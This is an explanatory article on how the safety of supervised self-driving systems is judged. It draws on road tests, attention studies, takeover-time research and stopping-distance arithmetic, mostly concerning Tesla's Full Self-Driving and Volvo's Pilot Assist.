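Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety, tested Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) over about 400 km during three days in July 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026), the car exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones it drove through around Brussels. Landymore (2026), in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*, reports that the car averaged 44 km/h in 55% of the 30 km/h zones and showed the driver the wrong limit in 90% of them, although it had recognised the sign moments earlier.

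The extra speed matters a great deal if somebody steps into the road. If a pedestrian is 13 metres ahead and the driver needs one second to start braking, then brakes hard at 8 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 30 km/h stops just short of the pedestrian. At 44 km/h, the car covers more than 12 metres before the brakes come on and hits the pedestrian at about 42 km/h. The wrong limit on the screen makes this harder to prevent, because a driver who checks the speed against it will often see a limit of 50 km/h.

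The group also tested the car on six cycle streets, where cyclists have priority and cars may not overtake them. The car did not show the correct speed limit on any of them. It tried to overtake cyclists, and the supervising driver had to abort the manoeuvre several times.

Landymore's headline is hard to reconcile with another of the group's findings, that the car "behaved cautiously and courteously around pedestrians and cyclists, often yielding proactively". Johanna.be didn't think this made up for the speeding. Both findings can be true, because a car can yield to every pedestrian it detects and still be going too fast to stop for one who appears late. A spokesman for the Flemish transport ministry replied that the driver "remains 100 per cent responsible" and that the system learns over time.

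Tesla had driven 5,000 km in Belgium before the Flemish approval. EVwire's *Belgium's Tesla FSD tests surpass 2,000 km, testing fleet adds more units* quotes De Ridder, the Flemish mobility minister, as saying the company used three cars. According to EVwire, the drives were meant to cover local features including trams, temporary signals at roadworks and bicycle streets. So either the cars handled bicycle streets better on the official drives than they did in July, or the authorities knew of the problem and left drivers to deal with it. De Ridder told Belga News Agency that a shortened test was enough because the Dutch regulator had shared all its data.

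In the US, AMCI Testing (2026), a commercial firm that evaluates cars, drove more than 1,000 miles with Tesla's system in fair weather. It praised the car's lane positioning and control, said the system had "dramatically improved", and called its repeated navigation errors unacceptable. Its director, Guy Mangiamele, worried that the improvement would "lull a driver into a false sense of security". That fear is reasonable, but AMCI did not study the drivers it concerns. The firm's press release gives no count of interventions, so readers cannot calculate a rate.

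Press rides are much shorter. Nissan invited journalists to ride through central Tokyo in a prototype Ariya running software from the British company Wayve, with a safety driver at the wheel. A TimesLIVE reporter writes that on a 30-minute route the car kept safe distances, gave priority to pedestrians and drove around a stationary vehicle partly blocking its lane. The only error the reporter mentions is that the indicator came on one street too early.

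### Five hundred events in Queensland

In a longer trial, Zuduo Zheng, a transport engineer at the University of Queensland, and his colleagues used a Tesla Model Y with Full Self-Driving every day for more than 100 days (Zheng, 2026, *We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days*). They recorded over 500 "safety-critical events", or about five a day, and intervened on every trip. In school zones and other places with time-restricted speed limits, they had to intervene more than 90% of the time.

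The total includes events that merely "revealed an important limitation", and it can't be turned into a rate per mile because the article gives no distance. Zheng also says the car often drove with a precision that people would struggle to match. He thinks clearer road markings and signs would prevent some of the errors, because most happened in everyday situations such as roundabouts and merges.

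If he is right about that, supervision may be easier in one respect than the fatal Ford crashes suggest, because a driver who has seen the car weave at the same small bridge every week knows to take over there.

### Missed pedestrians and motorcycles

The published accounts of the Belgian, AMCI and Tokyo drives don't describe a case in which the supervisor stepped in after the car failed to detect a motorcycle in its blind spot or a pedestrian. Neither do the first 61 events in the log Zheng kept from February to April (Zheng 2026, *First-hand Reports*). The car did well in several of those events. One dark evening it waited for a group of young pedestrians and then steered wide of one who seemed unsteady. In heavy traffic near a set of lights, it held back when the car ahead moved off, which puzzled Zheng until he realised a motorcyclist was coming through.

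The log contains two possible sensing failures. On one drive, in the shadow of a bridge, the Tesla's screen showed an SUV ahead but not the grey trailer it was towing. The automation was off at the time. On another drive, the Tesla slowed suddenly for a car that had stopped at a side road under some trees. The stopped car was not visible in the front camera's recording but was clear in the left pillar camera's.

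*Reuters* (2026), newmobility.news' summary of the news agency's investigation into Tesla's European application, makes a more worrying claim, that Dutch testing found the system "does not reliably detect motorcyclists". The article doesn't give the number of trials, the conditions or whether the riders were ahead or behind. It also puts the distance of the Dutch regulator's test at 1.8 kilometres, which can't be right for a programme that lasted more than a year and a half. The claim fits the braking tests with motorcycle targets, but it is weak evidence on its own.

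This evidence is limited, and it doesn't show that such misses are rare, because a supervisor can log a missed motorcycle only after noticing it. If the car cuts in front of a rider whom the supervisor hasn't seen either, and the rider brakes, the supervisor records the drive as uneventful.

### How much a clean drive proves

There is a simple way to work out how much a drive without failures can prove. Suppose the car fails at a constant average rate of r times per mile, and each failure is independent of the others. The chance of driving n miles without one is then e^(−rn). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean drive, set this chance to 5%:

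e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln(20) ÷ n ≈ 3/n

If a car drives n miles without a particular kind of failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate of that failure is 3/n per mile. If the true rate were higher, a drive of that length would be free of the failure less than one time in twenty. After 1,000 miles without the failure, the bound is 3 per 1,000 miles, or one every 333 miles. For many American drivers, that would be about one every ten days.

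| Driving without a failure | Failure rate it cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes (the Tokyo ride) | One every 10 minutes |
| 400 km (Johanna.be) | One every 133 km |
| 1,000 miles (AMCI) | One every 333 miles |
| 5,000 km (Tesla in Belgium) | One every 1,667 km |

The table shows the most that each distance could prove about the rate of a failure that never occurred on the drive, such as hitting a pedestrian. It doesn't mean that any of these cars fails at that rate.

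Deaths are too rare for any of these drives to measure their rate. The NTSB told the US Senate that 36,560 people were killed on American roads in 2018. Americans drove roughly 3.2 trillion miles that year, so there were about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car does no worse, testers would have to drive about 270 million miles without a death. After 1,000 miles without a death, the upper bound on the car's death rate is still about 270,000 times the national rate. Only a large fleet can cover enough miles, and fleet records have their own problems.

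Uber's experience shows that a long clean record can mislead. Its cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. If each was a full lap, that is 560,000 miles, enough to put an upper bound on the rate of pedestrian deaths of about one per 187,000 miles, which is hundreds of times the national rate for all road deaths. That bound also assumes that the laps were alike, but Uber kept changing the software, and few laps can have involved somebody walking a bicycle across that stretch at night.

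Short drives are much better at finding frequent failures. Johanna.be's car got the speed limit wrong on all six cycle streets it was tested on. If it failed on only 61% of such streets, the chance of six failures in a row would be about 5% (0.61⁶). So if the six were typical, the car probably fails on most cycle streets, which is enough to justify a warning to owners without further driving.

Testers can also learn more per mile by staging the situation they want to study. RDW, the Dutch regulator, says its own tests of Tesla's system comprised more than 1,000 runs. If a car passed 1,000 runs in which a pedestrian stepped out in front of it, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.3% per encounter, whereas a 1,000-mile drive might not include one such encounter. However, staged runs cover only the situations testers thought of.

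### Chosen routes and video

These figures represent ordinary driving only if the drive is a fair sample of it, which a demonstration seldom is. A company picks the route, the hour and the weather, and may have practised the route. AMCI drove in fair weather and plans to test rain and fog next, so its first 1,000 miles provide almost no evidence about the conditions in which cameras perform worst. Route selection can also make a test harder than ordinary driving. Johanna.be had good reason to concentrate on slow zones and cycle streets, and Zheng once deliberately took his car to an exceptionally complex roundabout, which it handled well, so neither record gives the error rate of an average trip.

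Selection is even stronger when a company can choose which drive to publish. A car that needs an intervention every 5 miles on average has a 14% chance of completing a 10-mile route without one. If the company films 20 attempts, it has about a 95% chance of getting at least one clean run, which it could publish unedited. A viewer would need to know how many attempts there were. Editing can also remove an intervention, and a view through the windscreen doesn't show whether a foot touched the brake. Clips of failures mislead in the opposite direction, since few people upload uneventful drives.

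Even unedited video can give the wrong idea of what a driver could have seen. In the dashboard footage from Tempe, Herzberg emerges from darkness about two seconds before impact. Tempe's police chief said soon after the crash that it would have been difficult to avoid in any mode of driving. But NTSB investigators who visited the road at the same hour found that visibility was much better than it appears in the video. In a police test there, an officer driving the same car at walking pace could make out a person with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The police later called the crash "entirely avoidable".

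### What an intervention hides

When a driver intervenes, nobody can observe what the car would have done next. Near a railway crossing, the vehicle ahead of Zheng stopped, and he slammed on the brakes because his Tesla might otherwise have stopped on the tracks. He was surely right to brake, but nobody knows whether the car was about to stop by itself. His log has many cases like this. When a bus swung into his lane and the Tesla slowed hesitantly, he took over "before it became unsafe". Other interventions had little to do with danger, such as when he switched the system off because a bumpy road had frightened his daughter.

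The number of interventions therefore doesn't show how many crashes were avoided. If a supervisor intervenes ten times in 1,000 miles, the car alone would crash about once every 1,000 miles if one in ten of those moments would have ended in a crash, but only once every 100,000 miles if one in a thousand would have. The test drive would look the same either way. The count also depends on the supervisor, because a nervous one takes over more often than a relaxed one in the same car. A company that wants a low count can tell its supervisors to wait longer before taking over.

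Testers can learn more about a car's failures by letting it continue instead of intervening early. Zheng once deliberately held back to see how far the Tesla would go in ignoring the road markings, and he called the result "shocking". But waiting also exposed other people to a risk they hadn't agreed to, and no responsible tester would try it with a pedestrian in the road.

Engineers can instead replay the recorded scene in simulation to see what the software would have done without the intervention. This is probably the best method for dangerous cases, though it depends on guesses about how other people would have moved. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk because small differences in her movement could change whether the car hit her.

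Interventions can also cause crashes. Before the Tempe crash, one of Uber's operators steered into a parked car after taking control to avoid an oncoming vehicle that had entered the lane.

A drive with no interventions is just as ambiguous, because it may mean that the car made no mistakes or that nobody was watching for them. The Tempe operator looked down for 26.5 seconds on her first lap that night, about 23 minutes before the crash, on the stretch of road where Herzberg later died. Nothing happened, so a tally of interventions would have counted that stretch in the car's favour.

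## Whether drivers stay attentive while the car drives

Counting interventions can't show whether drivers stay attentive, so researchers film them, track their eyes, or put something in the road and see who reacts. The choice of method matters because drivers can fail to supervise a car in several ways, and a camera can't detect all of them.

### How supervision fails

People get worse at watching for rare events the longer they watch. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In an experiment published in 1948, Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer tick round a blank dial for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed a larger share of the double steps after the first half hour.

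In driving simulators, drivers' attention seems to decline when they supervise automation. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024) describes an experiment by Greenlee and colleagues in which drivers pressed a button whenever a vehicle had stopped dangerously in their lane. Drivers supervising automation got worse during the drive at telling dangerous vehicles from safely stopped ones and raised more false alarms, while those steering by hand did as well at the end as at the start.

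Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 research review that automation complacency appears when people have another task competing for their attention. It doesn't require boredom or long periods of monitoring. They found it in both experts and novices, and practice alone did not eliminate it. One Tesla user quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* forgot to nudge the steering wheel, as the car required, because "I was listening to music or on a phone call or something".

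A driver can watch the road and still lose situation awareness, for example by not knowing that a motorcycle has moved up alongside. Researchers sometimes describe the driver's role in terms of a control loop. A driver who steers and watches is "in the loop", one who only watches is "on the loop", and one who does neither is "out of the loop". Partial automation requires the driver to stay on the loop, possibly for hours.

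Finally, a driver may see the hazard clearly but not realize they need to act, because they expect the car to respond. This failure is the hardest to detect from outside, since the driver is looking where they should.

### Drivers who hit what they were looking at

The best evidence for this last failure comes from a test track in Sweden. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) reported three experiments with 106 drivers, 76 of whom faced the situation the study is known for. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) later examined those 76 drivers' recordings in more detail in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*.

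Each driver sat in a Volvo XC90 that seemed to drive itself, but a safety driver in the back seat controlled it, which made it far more reliable than any automated system on sale. The Volvo followed another car for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h. Then the car ahead suddenly changed lanes, revealing either a bag of rubbish or an inflatable car about 60 metres away. The Volvo did not brake or warn the driver.

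At 70 km/h, hard braking takes about 24 metres, so the drivers had a little under two seconds to start braking, or they could steer around the object. Fifty-five avoided it. The other 21, or 28%, hit it with their eyes on it. (With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 39%.)

The researchers had told the drivers to supervise the car continuously and had given objects in the lane as an example of something they would have to deal with themselves. They also sent reminders to drivers who looked away too much, which kept the drivers' eyes on the road. Thirty of the 76 drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel, but they crashed about as often as the others and reacted no sooner.

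Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act, and 77% said they had not realised that they needed to intervene, or had realised too late. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed. Pipkorn and colleagues treat trust as an important part of the explanation. This is plausible, but the drivers rated their trust after the event, and hitting an inflatable car may well have led them to conclude that they had trusted the system.

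It may seem odd that a person could watch an obstacle approach and wait. But waiting looks more reasonable as the car gets better. Suppose that when the system works, it has started to brake by a certain point in 999 cases out of 1,000. The driver reaches that point and the car still hasn't braked. Either the car has failed or it is about to brake unusually late:

odds of failure = P(failure) ÷ (P(no failure) × 0.001)

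If the car fails on one hazard in 100, the odds are about 10 to 1, so the driver can be 91% sure that it has failed. If it fails on one in 10,000, the odds are 0.1 to 1 and the chance of failure is only 9%. The driver should brake in both cases, since a needless stab at the pedal costs so much less than a crash. But with the better car, an attentive driver with good instincts would still think that it was probably about to brake. (The figures are invented, and nobody does this sum at the wheel, but drivers do learn from experience roughly how often the car copes.)

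Where drivers looked during the preceding half hour gave some indication of who would crash, although where they looked at the critical moment did not. Of the drivers who crashed, 70% had paid relatively little attention to the road ahead during that half hour. Unusually fixed staring at the centre of the road and slow responses to reminders were also warning signs.

The experiment's main weakness is that all 76 drivers had been supervising automation, so it doesn't show how many people driving by hand would also have hit the object. Presumably some would have. People on a test track may also assume that the researchers will keep them safe.

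*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* partly fills the gap by comparing the two kinds of driving in a simulator. Drivers met hazards such as pedestrians by day and after dark. Automation made little difference to how soon they first looked at a hazard, apart from one result that the researchers suspect was due to chance. But while most drivers acted ahead of time when driving by hand, those supervising the automation began braking or steering significantly later, and so came closer to a collision. In both this study and the test-track experiment, drivers looked at the hazard but responded late or not at all.

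### A month with Pilot Assist

Researchers can learn little from half an hour on a test track about what people do in their own time. IIHS and MIT lent cars to volunteers in the Boston area for four weeks and filmed them. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) reported the first results. Ian Reagan of IIHS told The Truth About Cars, in *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020), that drivers who had got used to Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation, were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

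Ten drivers produced that figure. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, added two more groups, for a total of 29 drivers and about 8,600 miles on motorways and similar roads. Analysts looked for "visual-manual" tasks, meaning anything from holding a phone or pressing buttons to eating and grooming. This is the share of driving time that each group spent on them:

| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
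|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

At first, Groups A and B were more careful with Pilot Assist than without it. Two weeks later, they were doing things other than driving more than three times as much as before. Group C did so about a third of the time from the start.

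These figures probably reflect some growing complacency, but they are less reliable than they look. Group B used Pilot Assist for only about 0.6 hours in the last two weeks, so its 24.7% comes to roughly nine minutes of activity among ten people. Nearly all of that was eating, drinking, grooming and the like, with almost no use of a phone or the car's controls, and a couple of long meals could account for much of it. Group A's rise was not statistically significant for all tasks combined, and Group C's excess over manual driving was significant only in the first two weeks.

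The well-known finding about drivers taking their hands off the wheel is even less consistent. In the later analysis, drivers in Group A had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of their time using Pilot Assist in weeks 3 and 4, compared with 0.6% when driving manually. Drivers in Group B almost never took both hands off the wheel.

The groups also differed in ways that make them hard to compare. Volvo's dealer updated the cars between groups, first making the steering assistance cut out less often and later making the hands-on warnings more urgent. The researchers stressed the automation's benefits when they introduced it to Group C, and that group drove more and used the automation more. Any of these differences might explain why Group C was so relaxed.

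Drivers chose when to switch Pilot Assist on. If they waited to eat until they reached quiet stretches of motorway, and also used Pilot Assist there, eating and using the system would be correlated even if neither caused the other. The analysts left out video that was too dark to interpret, so the trial provides little evidence about night driving, when both of the fatal Ford crashes happened.

The study by Reagan and colleagues measures what drivers do with their hands more than where their attention is. Someone can watch the road while eating, or plan dinner with both hands on the wheel. They conclude that drivers pay reliably less attention with the partial automation they tested, but what they measured is closer to drivers doing more things besides driving. Still, it would be surprising if attention didn't suffer as well.

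Adaptive cruise control alone may also make drivers less attentive. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that volunteers in a Range Rover Evoque were more likely to look at or pick up a phone when using adaptive cruise control, which did not steer, than when driving manually. That tendency grew as they got used to the system, although they were no more likely to take both hands off the wheel.

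### Where drivers look

Where drivers look is a closer measure of their attention, though still an indirect one. Alberto Morando and colleagues at MIT (2021) studied Tesla owners on ordinary roads, using 290 recordings of drivers switching off Autopilot. With Autopilot on, drivers looked less at the road and more at things unrelated to driving than they did after switching it off, and they didn't compensate with longer looks ahead. Jalal Eddine and colleagues, summarising Morando's work, report that drivers spent 76% of their time looking at the road in manual driving and 64% with the automation on.

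The comparison around a disengagement makes Autopilot look a little worse than it should, because drivers often take over when something needs their attention, such as an exit or a slowing queue, and so would be watching the road closely just afterwards. But other research also suggests that drivers are less attentive while the car drives. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* cites earlier studies in which drivers using hands-off Level 2 systems spread their gaze more widely and looked less at the centre of the road and at places important for safety. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) reports that people in a simulator looked at a tablet more often while the car drove than when they drove it themselves.

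A total such as 64% also doesn't show how long each glance away lasts. A driver who looks away for one second in every four and a driver who looks away for five seconds in every twenty both watch the road 75% of the time. Suppose a hazard appears at a random moment, and a driver must be looking at the road within one second to have any chance of avoiding it. The first driver will always look back in time, but the second will be too late if the hazard appears in the first four seconds of a glance away, which happens 20% of the time (4 ÷ 20).

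Jalal Eddine and colleagues tested what drivers take in when they look away from their lane. In a simulator, 27 volunteers did two ten-minute drives past billboards, one by hand and one with automation, and then took a surprise memory test. They were more likely to look at the billboards when the automation was on, and more likely to recognise them later. Towards the end of the automated drive, they looked at the billboards less but remembered them just as well.

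So these drivers were still alert and used their spare attention to look at the scenery. That could be harmless, or even useful if there is a child at the roadside rather than an advertisement. Jalal Eddine and colleagues think it harms supervision, but they didn't test this with a hazard. The simulated road was also straight with no traffic ahead, so drivers had little else worth looking at.

### Drivers who caught the car's mistakes

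The strongest contrary evidence, also from MIT, is a study by Lex Fridman and colleagues (2019) of nearly 19,000 occasions on which Tesla drivers took over from Autopilot on real roads. Although the drivers used Autopilot for about a third of their miles, the researchers concluded that most were "functionally vigilant", meaning that they noticed and dealt with situations the automation might not handle. The researchers also concluded that automated driving does not inevitably make drivers lose vigilance.

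In one respect this is a better measure than eye direction. If a driver brakes in time for a stopped lorry, it doesn't matter much that they were looking at the radio ten seconds earlier. Drivers may look away mainly when they judge that it is safe, but counting their glances with a camera would still class this as inattention. Morando's and Fridman's findings are therefore compatible, because drivers can look away more and still watch the road when they need to.

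Fridman's team drew its sample from takeovers, which, like Zheng's log, leave out any hazard the driver never noticed. If the car misses 100 hazards, the driver catches 95, and luck or another road user prevents a crash in the other five, a researcher who collects takeovers finds 95 successes and no failures. Crashes would reveal some of the missing cases, but they are so rare that even a large study may contain none.

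Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected road recordings of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models, and focused on 6,206 in which the driver kept driving along the lane. When drivers braked or steered, they started before the automation switched off in 65.6% of cases. This shows that drivers often step in without waiting for the system to switch itself off, although the typical lead was under a tenth of a second because pressing the brake also switches the system off.

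Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 dangerous cases, including 323 in which the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of these, the vehicle was clearly visible in the video but missing, late or wrong in the recorded tracking data. The cause is uncertain, and the car's factory system may have detected a vehicle that the recording equipment missed. Still, some of these drivers were probably supervising as intended and caught a failure the car gave no warning of.

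Wang and Zhou didn't record where the drivers were looking, so it's unclear how many had been watching all along and how many looked up just in time. The recordings also come from drives with openpilot, a third-party system that either drove the car or logged what the factory system did. People who install openpilot are probably more interested in the technology than most owners, and may supervise it better.

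### Tesla's 513 million lane changes

Tesla has far more data than any university. In its dossier for European regulators, it counted 513 million lane changes that Full Self-Driving made in North America between 6 October and 5 December 2025. In 2.5% of them, the driver had received an alert about their eyes or hands in the previous seven seconds. In 0.6%, the alert was a request to look at the road. Tesla concludes that "drivers remain highly attentive".

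The percentages are low, but the fleet is so large that they still amount to about 13 million lane changes shortly after an alert of some kind, and 3 million after a request to look at the road, or about 50,000 requests a day. Tesla gives no comparable figure for manual driving, so it's hard to say whether 0.6% is good.

A bigger problem is that drivers can be inattentive without triggering an alert. An alert comes only after the driver has looked away for long enough, which was five seconds in Ford's system. If a monitor waits that long and restarts its timer whenever the driver looks up, a driver who repeatedly looks away for four seconds and back for one would have their eyes off the road 80% of the time without triggering an alert. Few people drive like that, but those who do would have the same alert count as people who never look away. Alert counts also miss drivers who are looking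 ahead but thinking about something else.

The average could also hide big differences between drivers. A rate of 2.5% might mean that every driver gets an alert before one lane change in 40 or, much more worryingly, that one driver in 20 gets an alert before half of their lane changes and the rest never get one.

Tesla did measure eye direction in a separate study of 28,307 lane changes in Europe, and this one has a manual comparison. It counted how many drivers made at least one relevant check in the five seconds before the car crossed the line:

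| Lane change | By hand | Full Self-Driving |
|---|---|---|
| To the left | 90.7% | 92.4% |
| To the right | 81.4% | 91.8% |

Tesla calls this strong evidence against complacency, but it tested its own engineering drivers, who supervise the system for a living. Tesla says rides with untrained drivers gave consistent results, which it submitted in a separate document. A "relevant check" could be a look at a mirror, a side window or the car's screen. A driver who looks only at the screen would get credit for a check, even though the screen can't show a motorcycle the software has missed.

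The two groups were also in slightly different situations. Drivers who decide to change lanes themselves may have checked the mirror before the five seconds began, while drivers whose car has just started indicating have a reason to check at that moment. The study does show that trained people can keep up good habits while supervising, but it is weak evidence about commuters who have owned the car for years.

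Tesla also reports that its cameras detected signs of fatigue 0.44 times per 1,000 motorway miles with Full Self-Driving on, against 1.34 times in manual driving. Supervising may well be less tiring than driving, which would help because a less tired driver should supervise better. But Tesla could not adjust its fleet data for the time of day, and people who drive by hand late at night would raise the manual figure. The detector may also miss more fatigue when the car is steering, if it relies partly on how the person drives.

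### What carries over to better systems

Most of the independent road evidence involves older technology. Reagan's volunteers drove a 2017 Volvo, and the Tesla owners in Fridman's and Morando's studies used early versions of Autopilot. These systems needed frequent correction, which keeps drivers in practice and reminds them what the car can't do. That may largely explain why Fridman's drivers did so well. If so, his result is the least applicable of the three to cars that seldom make mistakes.

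The Swedish experiment's imitation automation was better than that of real cars in 2018, so the experiment has become more relevant as real cars have improved. Simulator studies often make failures far more common than they are on the road. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), 24 people supervised a simulated car that silently steered towards a motorcyclist in every automated trial. Each trial lasted under two minutes, and the researchers had warned participants that the car might cause collisions. This design suits the study's aim, which was to learn how people correct a faulty car, but it can't show whether they would notice a fault after six months without one.

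On the earlier arithmetic, if the software improves tenfold, drivers' lapses must grow more than tenfold for the car to become more dangerous. The observed changes in drivers' behavior are much smaller. In Morando's figures, the share of time spent looking away from the road rises by half, from 24% to 36%. In the worst of Reagan's groups, other activities took up about two and a half times as much of the drivers' time with Pilot Assist as without it.

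This slightly supports Tesla's side of the argument. Both figures compare automation with manual driving, but the calculation requires comparing a good system with a better one. They also measure drivers' eyes and hands, while the number that matters is how often drivers miss a hazard that the car has missed. In Sweden that number was 28% among people who were looking straight at the hazard, so it could rise a great deal without any camera detecting the change.

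Attentiveness probably also varies a lot between owners of the same car. Zheng, the engineer in Queensland, recorded about five safety-critical events a day, which constantly reminded him that his Tesla needed supervising. An owner whose commute suits the software may go for months without one. That owner would expect the car to handle its first serious error, as the drivers on the Swedish track did after only 30 minutes.

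## How quickly a driver can take over

In a takeover, the driver resumes control from the automation, with or without a prompt from the car. How long this takes depends on what the driver was doing beforehand, how obvious the danger is, and when timing starts, so no single figure, such as Krikorian's five to eight seconds, applies to every driver.

### From noticing to steadying the car

Suppose a driver is reading a message on her phone when her car fails to slow for a stopped van. She first has to notice that something needs her attention, then look at the road, work out that the car is heading for the van, and decide whether to brake or steer. She also has to put down the phone, move her hands and feet to the controls and use them. The takeover is complete when the car is steady and no longer closing on anything.

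*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar sequence and cites an experiment in which moving the arms back to the wheel took longer than perceiving and understanding the signal. So a driver holding a phone starts at a disadvantage, even if she thinks quickly.

A driver who is watching the road with a foot near the brake can skip most of these steps. She still has to realise that the car isn't going to brake, and many of the drivers who crashed on the Swedish test track realised this too late or not at all.

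### Requests and silent failures

A takeover request alerts the driver that they must act. Drivers also take over unprompted, for instance to leave the motorway or because the car is following a lorry too closely, and can usually choose when to do so. After a silent failure, the driver must also take over unprompted, but within a limited time and without any alert that action is needed.

Most experiments measure how drivers respond to a takeover request, and their results don't transfer to silent failures, in which the car gives no warning. A request alerts the driver and removes any doubt about whether the car will cope on its own. It also gives researchers a clear moment to start timing. In a silent failure, they could start when a van ahead comes into view, when the car should have begun to brake, or when a person could first have seen that it wasn't braking. The same driver's takeover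 time might be six seconds by the first definition and one second by the last.

Times measured after a takeover request may be too long for an attentive Level 2 driver who recognises the failure, and far too short for one who doesn't recognise it. Participants in request experiments often play a game or watch a film, because a Level 3 driver is allowed to look away, and some of these tasks slow their response. A Level 2 driver who is supervising properly has no such task to interrupt.

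### How researchers measure takeovers

In a simulator, researchers can show every participant the same emergency at the same moment. But participants can't get hurt, so they may react more slowly than they would on a road. Test-track studies use real cars and soft obstacles, but usually have few participants. Road recordings capture real traffic and danger, but researchers can't control or repeat what happens.

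Researchers usually measure takeover time, which runs from the car's request to take over, or the appearance of the hazard, to the driver's first real input. Many count an input once the driver has turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal 10% of the way. A short takeover time isn't always good. In some studies, drivers who had little time to respond reacted fast but braked or steered dangerously hard.

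Researchers therefore also record how sharply people brake and steer, and how close they come to a crash. Time to collision is how long a car would take to hit an obstacle if neither changed speed, and it equals the gap between them divided by the speed at which the car is closing. A car 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 4 seconds. The lowest value during an episode measures how close the car came to a crash. For steering errors, the equivalent is the time before the car would leave its lane.

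A driver's reaction time does not always show how long the driver needs to get the car under control. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, a simulator study of Level 3 driving, 30 participants reacted in 3.12 seconds on average. Visibility, the gap to the car ahead and that car's changes in speed had no significant effect on reaction time, but the gap and the speed changes did affect how long participants took to get their own car under control.

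### What 129 experiments found

Zhang and colleagues gathered 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry.

The most useful results compare two conditions within the same experiment:

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
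|---|---|
| More time available before the hazard | 1.35 s longer |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 s longer |
| Looking at something else with the hands free | 0.29 s longer |
| Receiving a request instead of none | 0.58 s shorter |
| Taking over for the second time instead of the first | 1.00 s shorter |

Practice makes drivers one second faster at taking over, which makes these figures hard to apply to real cars. Most of the experiments tested the same people under several conditions, so they got practice, while an owner may drive for months before the first serious takeover.

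When researchers compared drivers with and without a takeover request in the same experiment, drivers were faster with one. The raw averages across experiments show the opposite, at 2.75 seconds with a request and 2.40 without, but the experiments with requests more often involved Level 3 cars, with longer warnings and participants busy with something else. The average for Level 2 as a whole was 2.14 seconds, though that comes from only 62 of the 520 results.

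Nearly all the experiments used simulators, and only five used a real car. Zhang and colleagues excluded experiments that required a hand on the wheel, so their figures apply best to hands-free driving. More importantly, the averages leave out participants who never reacted. If the Swedish researchers had reported only an average takeover time, their results might have left out some of the 21 drivers who hit the object.

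Drivers who are slowest to take over cause more crashes than average drivers. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people to take over from a simulated car without time pressure. They were slower, and their times varied more, when they had been reading a newspaper than when they had been monitoring the car. Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* gives the range as 1.9 to 25.7 seconds at a simulated 70 mph. At that speed, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

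Drivers with time to spare may finish a sentence, adjust the seat and check the mirrors before taking the wheel, so a 25-second takeover doesn't mean anyone would take that long to brake for a van. The range of times is more relevant to a Level 3 car approaching the end of a mapped motorway than to a silent failure. Still, the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) recommends designing for the range of drivers instead of the average, which is sound advice for both.

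### Stopping from 67 mph

A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the driver brakes plus the distance it covers while braking:

d = vt + v²/2a

Take a speed v of 30 metres per second (67 mph) and hard braking a of 7 metres per second squared. Braking then takes 64 metres, and each second of takeover time t adds another 30. The last column shows what happens if a stopped car comes into view 100 metres ahead, the clock starts at that moment and the driver only brakes:

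| Takeover time | Total stopping distance | Obstacle 100 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 94 m | Stops 6 m short |
| 2.7 s | 145 m | Hits it at about 56 mph |
| 7 s | 274 m | Hits it at 67 mph, before braking |

A driver who is watching and ready to brake takes roughly one second to respond, and the average take-over time across the 129 experiments is 2.7 seconds. The 7-second figure comes from an earlier review, cited by Zhang and colleagues, which concluded that any shorter warning is not enough for a fully distracted driver.

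A request 7 seconds before the obstacle gives the driver 210 metres. A driver who takes 2.7 seconds to brake stops with about 65 metres to spare. A silent failure gives no warning, so the driver may not notice it until the car doesn't slow where it normally would.

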